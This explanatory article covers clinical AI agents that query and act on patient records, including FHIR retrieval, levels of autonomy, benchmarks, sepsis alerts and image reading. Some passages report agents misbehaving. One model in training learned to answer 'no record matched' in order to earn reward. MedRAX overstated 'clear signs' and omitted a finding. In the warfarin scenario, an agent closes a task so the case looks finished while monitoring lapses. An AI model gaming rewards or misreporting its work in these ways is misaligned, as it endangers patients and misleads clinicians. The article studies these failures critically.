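# Clinical AI agents that act on patient data, and what they must show before they are used

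## What is a clinical AI agent, and how does it differ from earlier medical software?

A clinical AI agent is software that carries out a clinical task in several steps by looking up patient data, planning, and taking actions through other programs. It usually runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text and can call other programs. Hospitals have used decision-support software for decades, but most of it only gives warnings or estimates. An agent chooses its own next step, and some agents can also change the patient's record, which is how hospitals start and stop care. Most of the research on these agents dates from 2025 or later, and most of it took place in simulations.

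### One patient, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 71-year-old woman with heart failure has a routine blood test that shows a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L. The normal range ends at about 5.0, and a level this high can disturb the heart's rhythm. The laboratory's result message triggers the agent.

The agent requests her kidney function, because failing kidneys retain potassium, and the results show that her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, has risen by half since the spring. It requests her list of medicines, which includes lisinopril and spironolactone. Both raise potassium. It also requests the report of that morning's ECG, the electrical tracing of the heart, which describes a normal rhythm. The agent plans to stop the spironolactone and to repeat the blood test urgently, since blood cells that burst in the tube can produce a falsely high potassium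 reading. It drafts two orders and puts them in the physician's queue, which does not yet change the patient's care. An order is an instruction in the record that triggers care, such as a blood test, a scan, a drug or a referral.

Each of those requests was a tool call. The LLM generates a short structured request, ordinary software runs it, and the LLM receives the reply as text before generating the next step.

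The requests go to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital or clinic system that stores patient data and that clinicians use to place orders. EHR systems store data in different ways, so software generally reaches them through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common standard for reading and writing health data. FHIR divides a record into typed pieces. A laboratory result is an "Observation", a prescription is a "MedicationRequest", and a request for a blood test is a "ServiceRequest". An agent can request, for example, every potassium Observation for one patient over the past 90 days.

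To request a patient's potassium results, an agent needs a shared way to identify the test, because one laboratory may label it "K" and another "Potassium, serum". LOINC, a coding system for laboratory tests and other measurements, gives potassium in serum or plasma the code 2823-3 and potassium in urine a different one. RxNorm does the same for drugs, so the ingredient lisinopril has one code regardless of brand name. These codes make requests exact, but an agent that uses the wrong one may get no error, only an empty list, which looks the same as the list for a patient who was never tested.

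In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) list turning clinical intent into an exact query as an open problem, and warn that errors in the code an agent generates can lead to unsafe conclusions. Much of the patient record has no clinical codes because clinicians write it as free-text notes. Xu and colleagues describe a system called Infherno that converts these notes into FHIR resources and checks the terms against SNOMED CT, a large dictionary of clinical concepts.

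### The loop, stated a little more formally

The whole record at a given moment is *s*, and the agent's history is *h*, which contains its instructions, all its past requests and the replies it received. At each step, the LLM uses *h* to produce an action *a*. If *a* is a read, the reply *o* contains a small part of *s*, and *s* does not change. If *a* is a write, the record changes to *s′*, and *o* only confirms the change. The agent adds *a* and *o* to *h* and repeats the process until it finishes or hands the case to a person.

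The agent has only *h*, which contains only what it requested, and never *s*. If it hadn't requested the medicine list, its plan wouldn't have accounted for the spironolactone, however sound its reasoning from the rest. The record itself can also be incomplete, since the patient may be using a potassium-based salt substitute that nobody wrote down. Each write also changes what comes next. Once the order to stop spironolactone takes effect, any person or software that opens the record tomorrow will see a patient who doesn't take it.

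Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide the same cycle into planning, action, reflection and memory. Planning breaks a goal such as "optimize anticoagulation for this patient" into steps, and action carries them out through tools. Memory covers the current encounter and what is kept from earlier ones. Dinc and Ardic use "reflection", the term most open to misreading, to mean checks for missing data, contradictions and unreliable recommendations, with a log that people can audit. They advise against agents that modify themselves without oversight, because that makes behaviour hard to reproduce and makes it unclear who is accountable.

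### Alerts, scores and chatbots

The rule-based alert is the agent's oldest predecessor. Experts write a condition and a consequence, such as showing a warning if potassium exceeds 6.0. The software has no memory or goal, and it always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easy to test. However, the alert fires even if the patient's physician dealt with the problem an hour ago.

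Prediction scores came with statistical and machine learning. A model takes in many values at once and returns a number, such as a 12% risk that a patient's potassium will become dangerous within a week, and someone then has to decide how to respond. Newer models combine images, notes and laboratory values, but Dinc and Ardic point out that many of them still make a single inference and stop.

If a physician pastes the laboratory results and the medicine list into an LLM chatbot, it can discuss what to do about the 12% and may well suggest the same repeat test and drug change as the agent did. But the physician has to choose what to paste and act on the answer. Xu and colleagues made a similar distinction in their survey, excluding studies that prompted a general-purpose model with a medical question unless the system also had components for planning, orchestration or tool use.

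Researchers judge alerts and scores by counting right and wrong flags, and they use the same measures when an agent detects or diagnoses something. Suppose a score is meant to flag patients who will develop dangerously high potassium, and 50 of 1,000 patients will develop it.

| | Develops high potassium | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
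| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the test flags, in this case 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, 855 of 950, which is also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it is only 45 of 140, or 32%. It is so much lower because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 95 false flags. On a ward where half the patients have the condition, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 90%. If a developer reports only sensitivity and specificity, a hospital also needs to know how common the condition is among its patients to work out how many flags will be wrong.

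### What changes when software can write to the record

If software only sends alerts, those 95 false flags waste clinicians' time and try their patience. If it places an order on every flag, 95 people are stuck with a needle or taken off a drug for no reason. The error rate is the same, but no one checks the output before it affects the patient.

Clinicians seem to notice the difference. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), physicians and nurses distinguished between consulting a tool and delegating part of a workflow to one, though the interview briefing had not introduced that distinction. One nurse welcomed the idea of automatic coordination but said they would still want to know what the system had done.

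An agent that can write to the patient record can also cause harm through a series of steps that each seem harmless. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, give a hypothetical example involving warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular clotting tests. A patient with stable results is travelling when the next test is due. Under a protocol approved by clinicians, an agent postpones the test, continues the drug, reports that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step may be defensible. But if the closed task held the only reminder, and no named person is responsible for the postponed test, the patient keeps taking warfarin without anyone monitoring their clotting. This can happen without a wrong diagnosis, because the agent's own changes to the record make everything look finished. An alert or chatbot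 could not cause this alone, because neither can close a task.

### Five levels of autonomy

"The agent can write" covers anything from a draft that waits for approval to a drug change that takes effect overnight. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the wider field, distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve from placing an order autonomously, as different levels of agency. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a scale of five levels, A0 to A4, for telling such cases apart. They apply it to documented systems and to scenarios of their own, but the examples below use the potassium patient.

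| Level | Name | The potassium case at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays her last five potassium results and explains what the test measures. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a repeat test and stopping spironolactone. The physician writes any orders. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares both orders. Neither takes effect until the physician approves it for this patient. |
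| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It places the repeat test without asking whenever a result passes a limit that the hospital set in advance. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages her potassium for months, changing drugs, test dates and its own plan as results arrive. |

The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorizes it case by case. Liu and Liu also describe a configuration by how strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach, and how freely its scope can adapt, but they do not use these to set the level.

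Two of the steps on this scale matter most. The first is from A1 to A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that can be executed. A physician who reads "consider stopping spironolactone" must open the chart, find the drug and enter the change, and each of those steps is a chance to notice a problem. A physician who receives a finished order needs only one click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorization for the individual case before the action goes out. Informed authorization is difficult on a busy ward, and a click does not prove that the physician was informed.

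Moving from A2 to A3 removes the click that approves each action for an individual patient. People still set the limits, and they may have approved the protocol months earlier. The agent in the warfarin example works this way, and a marketed product may too. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, hospital physician Rajiva Gupta writes that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Gupta doesn't classify this task, but it belongs at A3 if a patient receives a new dose that no clinician has individually approved.

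Liu and Liu assign a level to a pairing of task and action within a hospital's workflow, not to a product. The potassium agent can display results at A0, recommend the drug change at A1 and prepare the repeat test at A2, all in the same minute. The same agent can also run at different levels in two hospitals. In one, a drafted order waits until a physician signs it. In the other, it goes through after thirty minutes unless someone objects. Because silence is not explicit authorization, the second hospital is running the agent at A3, perhaps without having decided to. A vendor who advertises "a level 2 agent" therefore leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know, including which tasks and actions the level covers and in what workflow.

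*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (2026) also splits a workflow into tasks, but rates each task by clinical risk, time pressure, how easily someone can verify the output, and how far the task depends on a physician's judgment in context. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, because this one rates how dangerous it would be to delegate a task and the other rates how much of it a hospital has delegated.

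The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels, L0 to L3. Its example of L3 is assembling prior results, drafting an order and queuing it for sign-off, which is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. A human therefore signs off at level 3 on Ye and Dineen's scale, but not on Liu and Liu's. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026), level 2 software only makes recommendations and changes nothing by itself.

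Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and expect levels A1 or A2 to remain the right choice for some tasks. They tie any delegated authority to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. They also concede that their scale needs independent testing, including tests of whether different people would assign the same system the same level.

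### How many such agents are there?

The number of studies on AI agents in healthcare depends heavily on how "agent" is defined. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, used a strict definition that required a system to be built around an LLM, break a task into steps, keep intermediate results in memory, use outside tools and correct itself in a loop. They excluded chatbots, as well as systems that only retrieve documents before answering. Their search, which ran to December 7, 2025, found 1,070 records, and 43 studies qualified, 36 of them from 2025. Their breakdown by year adds up to 44, so the total may be off by one.

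Not all 43 agents could have handled the potassium patient. They include a system that analyses sets of genes, one that maps dengue outbreaks and a chatbot for pilgrims on the Hajj. Njei and colleagues found that most evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories, with few clinical pilots or real-world deployments, and that studies rarely reported health or safety outcomes for patients.

Xu and colleagues accepted any system with at least one agent-like property, such as tool use or memory across steps. Their search on October 21, 2025 returned 1,106 records, almost the same number as the other team's search, and they kept 223 studies. The two teams searched partly different databases, so their definitions can't explain all of the fivefold difference in studies kept, but a difference that large is a reason to be wary of claims about how many "healthcare agents" exist.

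The potassium case is unusual because an incoming laboratory result starts the agent. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) scored 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 on what each system could do. In about 92% of them, a person had to start the agent because events such as a new laboratory result could not. The typical agent of that period looked up information and gave advice. About 76% of the systems fully implemented the use of outside knowledge, while about 59% did not implement treatment planning and prescription at all.

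All three searches ended before 2026, and models have improved considerably since. More recent work includes MIRA, an agent tested in simulated records, and PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long EHR tasks. Hospital use has moved more slowly. In a November 2026 paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu still describe real-world deployment as being at an early stage, with some applications in diagnosis and clinical management but most agents doing administrative work.

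## How does an agent find and read laboratory results and vital signs?

Suppose the physician treating the woman with high potassium asks the agent, "Has her potassium been above 5.5 since the spring?" The agent has to pick the right type of record, use this hospital's code for the test, read each value in the right unit, and sort the results by time. It also has to fit them into the model's context, the text the model can take in at once. A mistake at any of these steps usually produces a believable answer, such as an old number, a number from another test, or "no results found".

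*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests these steps with 2,931 questions about individual patients. The questions came from healthcare professionals, and the correct answers come from de-identified records of real hospital patients. The best agent tested ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and answered 50% of the questions correctly. A language model (an "LLM judge") graded the agents' answers, and it agreed with human graders on 97% of a sample of 500.

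### Choosing the record and the code

For one test question, the agent had to count how many times a patient had had ostomy output since early December. It fetched 98 Procedure records, found no ostomy output among them and answered 0. The correct answer was 68. The agent missed these measurements because the hospital stores them as Observations.

Another question was when a patient's respiratory rate had first fallen below 23 that day. The agent searched for LOINC code 9279-1, the standard code for respiratory rate, but these records use a local code, 220210. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that no such measurement existed. An agent can avoid this error by first fetching a few records to see how the hospital labels them, though this takes extra steps.

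An agent can make a similar mistake with drug records, because FHIR lets a prescription either name the drug or point to a separate Medication record that names it. One agent, asked how many times a patient had been prescribed famotidine, looked only for names in the prescription itself and counted 0 instead of 1. In the potassium case, the same mistake would cause an agent to miss the spironolactone.

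The wording of a question can also change the result. In *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), another test on FHIR records, agents that fetched records first and then looked for the answer did better with clinicians' wording than with patients', probably because clinicians' terms resemble the text in the record. Agents that wrote a precise query first did better with patients' wording. No model exceeded 42% on the test.

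An agent with a correct plan can still fail if it fills in a request incorrectly. In *Almanac Copilot*, Zakka, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave 300 record-related tasks to an agent built on a model small enough to run inside a hospital. It completed 74% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-4. Most failures of the better models involved invented content in the requests, and some requests had patient ID numbers and dates mixed up.

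### When "nothing found" is the right answer by luck

Many of these errors end in an empty list. About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty answer, so an agent can be marked correct when a faulty search returns nothing. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, observed this while training a model by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. The model first learned to report that no record matched, which was the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later learned to answer from the data.

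*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers asked the agent whether a patient's chart supported a claim, for example that the patient received a certain vaccine at the last completed visit. The agent could label the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. For each of 225 synthetic patients, they kept the question fixed and changed the chart so that each of the four labels was correct in turn.

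FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so a search for visits with the status "completed" fails. When researchers told one agent this, the share of tasks it got fully right rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on cases where the correct label was "insufficient evidence", its agreement with that label fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Before the hint, failed searches had sometimes led to the correct label by accident. Once the agent could find the visit, it had to interpret the records and often did so incorrectly. The change appeared again with 48 new patients and a second model.

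Cuturrufo and colleagues scored strictly, and one unnecessary citation could make an answer fail. The 51.3% therefore probably understates how often a clinician would accept the agent's answer. The misreadings still matter. A MedicationRequest shows that someone asked for a drug, which doesn't prove that a nurse gave it. An Observation marked "entered-in-error" is a mistake in the record and shouldn't count as a negative result. In one example, the model found and cited a record showing that an HPV vaccination was not done, then labelled the evidence conflicting when it refuted the claim.

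### Units and reference ranges

A glucose of 16 is dangerously low in mg/dL, the usual unit in the United States. It is far too high in mmol/L, the usual unit in Britain, because 16 mmol/L is about 288 mg/dL. An agent that drops the unit could recommend sugar for a patient who needs insulin. FHIR has a field for the unit beside each value, so ordinary code can convert the value, or stop and alert someone when the unit is missing.

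People who write tests for agents can make this kind of mistake too. *ART* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) describes nine "potassium replacement" cases in which agents called borderline values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL "not low". Laboratories normally report potassium in mmol/L or mEq/L, and a potassium of 2.0 in those units would be severely low, not borderline. The values look like magnesium results, for which 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL is normal. If they are, the agents may have been right to call them "not low".

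To interpret a result, an agent also needs the reference range, the span of values that the laboratory considers normal. Ranges can depend on the patient's age and sex and on the laboratory's method and instrument. According to *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, LLMs can make up inaccurate reference information. An agent should therefore use the range that came with the result, not one recalled from training.

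Models from a few years ago often misclassified test results even when given the reference range. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) gave three models test results from the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each result came with its reference range, and the models had to say whether it was below, within or above that range. Llama 2 Chat correctly classified 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. OASST, the best of the three, correctly classified 70.2% and 77.2%. The data's terms of use kept the researchers from sending records to GPT-4, so the results cover only an older generation of open models.

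*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same collection of patients. Across 1,190 cases, the models' average accuracy in classifying laboratory values ranged from 71.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 85.4% for GPT-4.1. These averages include normal results, so they aren't directly comparable with Hager and colleagues' figures for low and high ones. Models have also improved since. But 85% is a poor score on a comparison that one line of code can do without error, and an agent that can run code has no reason to leave it to the LLM.

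Reading results more accurately does not guarantee a better diagnosis. Bedi and colleagues built a system from the best model for each task, and it interpreted 85.5% of laboratory values correctly. It diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for another multi-agent system.

### Putting the results in order

A server may return results in any order unless the request specifies one. When Mantravadi and colleagues asked agents for a patient's latest laboratory value, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 42.5% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 54.5%. Both reached 100% after the researchers told them to sort by date. The earlier failures were largely due to a missing instruction in the query rather than poor reasoning. The same mistake could lead an agent to act on the woman's potassium of 6.1 after a repeat test had come back normal.

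Averages over time were harder. When asked for the mean of a patient's results over the past 24 hours, GPT-4o-mini was right 28% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%. Some errors came from omitting measurements inside the time window and others from arithmetic. The researchers, who work at the company Centific, call their results preliminary. They tested only these two models, both from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

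Each result also has more than one time. If a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:00, the result describes the patient at 6:00. An agent that sorts results by reporting time could conclude that a drug given at 7:00 had failed to lower the patient's potassium, even though the nurse drew the blood before the patient took the drug.

Vital signs make the problem larger, because a bedside monitor that saves one heart rate per minute produces 1,440 values a day. Summaries can reduce this volume. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from contradictory evidence, gives models minimum, average and maximum values. One example is a 68-year-old man whose respiratory rate ranged from 18 to 30. That summary fits both a patient whose rate climbed to 30 over the day and one who started at 30 and recovered. Adding the latest value and the time of the peak would distinguish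 them in a few extra words.

Hager and colleagues kept only the first result of each repeated test, so their models couldn't detect trends. By contrast, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes a kidney care agent that would continually update a record of the patient's condition, using laboratory results, vital signs, notes, data from dialysis machines and possibly data from wearable devices. This design has not been tested in a trial.

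### Fitting a long record into the model

The average patient in FHIR-AgentBench has about 9,000 FHIR resources, or roughly 3 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Lee and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens, enough for about 100 resources. The agent also cannot tell from the question how many resources it will need. Four-fifths of the questions depend on two or fewer, but one depends on 2,257.

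An agent can also miss results without getting an error message. FHIR servers often split large results into pages, with a link to the next page, and an agent that reads only the first page may treat it as the full list. If it is asked for the highest potassium since the spring, it may report only the highest value on that page.

Agents answer questions about these records more accurately when they can write code. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of the o4-mini agent, both able to make several requests in a row. The version that read the records directly answered 20% of questions correctly, while the version that could also write code to filter and count them answered 50% correctly. Both retrieved a similar share of the records they needed. Among questions for which the agents had found everything they needed, they did better when they had retrieved fewer irrelevant records.

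Hager and colleagues saw something similar in diagnosis. Their models generally did better after the researchers removed all normal laboratory results. This fix is worrying because a normal result can rule out a disease. An agent may also fail to use a record it has retrieved. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved a patient's adrenal diagnosis code but left it out of its output.

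### How much better are newer agents?

Knorr and colleagues tested several models on 424 of the FHIR-AgentBench questions.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% |
| GLM-5 | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on this task | 76.7% |

The small trained model beat much larger ones, which suggests that familiarity with the records matters more than general ability. But it was trained on a server that held the same 100 patients' records as the test, so it had learned how that server stores data. A hospital that uses different local codes might have to repeat the training. Many of the remaining failures involved following the link from a prescription to its drug. Knorr and colleagues consider 77% well below what autonomous clinical use would require.

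A live server can introduce further faults. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) took 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions and introduced five kinds of fault into the tools that agents use to read records. Across 500 attempts with the GPT-OSS model, a plain agent answered 133 correctly, a version called "informed execution" answered 175, and one with the MedGuard safeguards answered 187. MedGuard's advantage over informed execution was not statistically significant in any of the four models tested.

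Scores can be much higher on other records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 16 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients undergoing breast cancer screening or treatment. A model with 70 billion parameters reached 94.8% accuracy, and one with only 4 billion reached 91.1%. The questions, patients and records all differ from those in FHIR-AgentBench, so it's unclear which difference explains the gap. But because scores vary this much, a hospital can't assume an accuracy figure from one record system will hold in another.

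### Why a missing result is also information

Clinicians order tests because something worries them. A patient with a lactate result probably looked ill enough for someone to check for poor blood flow, even if the result was normal. A blood test at 3 a.m. usually means that someone thought it could not wait until morning. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the test predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

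A model trained on such data can learn to recognize the clinician's suspicion instead of the disease. It will look accurate in old records, but it adds little if its score rises only after a physician has ordered the tests. It may also fail when testing habits change. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in every emergency patient, having a lactate result no longer means that anyone was worried. An agent that orders tests itself would also change testing patterns.

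Agents that read a chart without such training face a simpler version of the problem: they have to decide what an absent result means. If a chart has no result for troponin, the blood marker of heart damage, that doesn't mean the patient's troponin was normal. In one of the errors that SUP-MIMIC documents, a model had no imaging of a patient's neck and used the patient's age to support a diagnosis of spinal degeneration.

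### When the measurement itself is wrong

An agent can do every step correctly and still get a wrong number. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the reading. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with oxygen measured directly in arterial blood. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which most clinicians would find acceptable, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second group of patients, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

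An agent that gives oxygen only below 92% would therefore miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. It can't correct this by searching the record unless someone has also taken an arterial sample. LOINC has separate codes for pulse oximeter and arterial readings, so an agent can tell them apart if the hospital uses those codes and the agent doesn't merge both under "oxygen saturation". Race is only a rough substitute for skin colour, which most records don't contain. It makes more sense for an agent to request an arterial sample when a reassuring reading doesn't fit the patient's other findings than to adjust the reading by race.

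### Sepsis alerts and continuous monitoring

Hospitals have years of experience with software that monitors laboratory results and vital signs around the clock. Much of that experience is with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives. These systems are mostly prediction scores, but the same arithmetic would apply to an agent that monitors patients.

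Suppose 2% of patients have sepsis, and an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 16 of the 20 with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it, so only 14% of its alerts are correct, compared with 32% for the potassium score. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 98.4%.

Repeated checks make this worse. If a system checks a healthy patient every hour for three days and gives a false alert on 1% of checks, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 52%. The real figure would be lower because consecutive readings are similar, but specificity per check can still be far higher than specificity per patient.

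The Epic Sepsis Model, a score built into a widely used EHR system, did worse than the 14% example. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold tested, the score had 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The study also measured how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. The result was 0.63, compared with 0.50 expected by chance and the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported.

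In a later study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a similar value of 0.62 when they used scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the value fell to roughly chance. Much of the score's apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that someone was already treating the patient for sepsis.

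The best-known favourable evidence concerns TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed its use at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

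That number does not measure what would have happened without TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study compared fast with slow responses, and clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognize or treat. Adjustment can only partly remove such differences. The senior author also founded the company that sells the system. The study still provides reasonable evidence that alerts can help when staff act on them.

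*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of an Epic sepsis alert in 598 patients at one emergency department. Physicians and a pharmacist received the alerts for one group, while the alerts stayed hidden for the other group, which received standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours under standard care. A score that ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital can apparently still speed up treatment in an emergency department where a pharmacist is ready to act on it.

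## How well can an agent interpret medical images?

An agent can get information from a medical image by reading a radiologist's report or by sending the image to a specialized image model. If its LLM is a vision-language model, trained on images as well as text, the agent can also process the image directly. On hard cases, general vision-language models still score below radiologists, though the gap has narrowed quickly since 2025. The best evidence for reading images without a clinician comes from systems built to answer a single fixed question.

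### Reading the report

The agent in the potassium case read the report of the woman's ECG, not the tracing. Reports are text in the record, so any LLM can use them. The images are usually stored in a separate archive, and many tests of agents, including PhysicianBench, leave them out.

An agent that relies on a report will miss whatever the report's author missed or left out. The woman's ECG report describes a normal rhythm, but high potassium can cause tall, pointed T waves early on, while the rhythm is still normal. If the report doesn't mention T waves, the agent can't tell whether they looked normal or were abnormal and went unreported.

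*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared routine reports from four Danish hospitals with a more careful expert reading of the same chest X-rays. The reports noted an abnormality in 72% of the X-rays that the experts considered abnormal, and in 93.5% of those with a critical abnormality. Radiologists may leave out an old and harmless finding on purpose, and the agent cannot tell these omissions from mistakes.

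### Calling an image model as a tool

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma et al., 2025) describes an agent for chest X-rays that runs on GPT-4o and can call several specialized models. One model estimates the probability of each of 18 conditions. Others outline organs, locate a finding from a description, draft a report or answer questions about the image.

In one example, a user asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The agent chooses effusion and uses another model to locate it, which returns the coordinates of a box. When the user asks for an outline of the more affected lung, the agent concludes from the box that the right lung is more affected.

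If the classifier is wrong, every later step is wrong too. The second model's box doesn't confirm the classifier's result, because the agent had already told that model what to find. In the final answer, the agent replaces the classifier's probabilities with "clear signs" of effusion and leaves out the atelectasis. The classifier covers only 18 conditions, so its output could not have included any other disease.

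Tools can also contradict each other. In another example, one tool misidentified a chest tube, but the agent reached the right answer by using the others. However, Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAX sometimes has difficulty resolving such conflicts and has no robust way to measure its uncertainty. Xu and colleagues also list conflicting tool outputs as an open problem for X-ray agents.

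MedRAX correctly answered 63.1% of 2,500 six-choice questions based on 675 published cases, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone. On a separate test that required telling similar findings apart, it scored 52.6%, when guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but developers still use the same design, in which a general model calls specialized ones. In *One state, many questions* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 sends its questions about tissue slides to a specialized pathology model called Opsis-S.

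### Viewing the image directly

A chest X-ray is a single picture, but a CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and a digital pathology slide can have billions of pixels. An agent that views these images itself has to choose where to look. Xu and colleagues describe pathology agents that inspect a small overview of the slide and then zoom in on suspicious regions. With CT, an agent also has to recognize when spots on neighbouring slices belong to the same lesion.

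*HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives examples of Claude Opus 5.5 interpreting chest CT scans. On one scan, the agent loaded the file, viewed slices with display settings for lung and soft tissue, and classified all five listed findings correctly. On another, it examined several planes, measured tissue density, and matched the reference answer on five of six findings. It ruled out a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, but the reference answer included one. The reference answer came from a report, so a clinician would have to check the scan to know whether the agent or the reference answer was wrong.

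When an agent views an image directly, it passes only its description of the image to the next step. It records a finding such as "No hiatal hernia" in its history the same way whether the finding is true or false, often without a probability or a mark on the image that someone could check.

### Compared with radiologists

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five general models on 50 difficult cases (24 CT, 13 X-ray and 13 MRI). Each case had one correct diagnosis that a reader could reach from the imaging alone. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. The same group tested a newer model on these cases in November 2025 (CRASH Lab, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

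| Reader | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Google's models gained 22 points in about three months. But the scores are imprecise because the test had only 50 cases. GPT-5's 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 42%. The researchers also chose cases for their difficulty, so the scores don't measure how often a model would misread scans in everyday practice.

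A second version of the test has 200 cases and includes models from mid-2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, had the highest raw accuracy of the models and came close to the radiologists on that measure.

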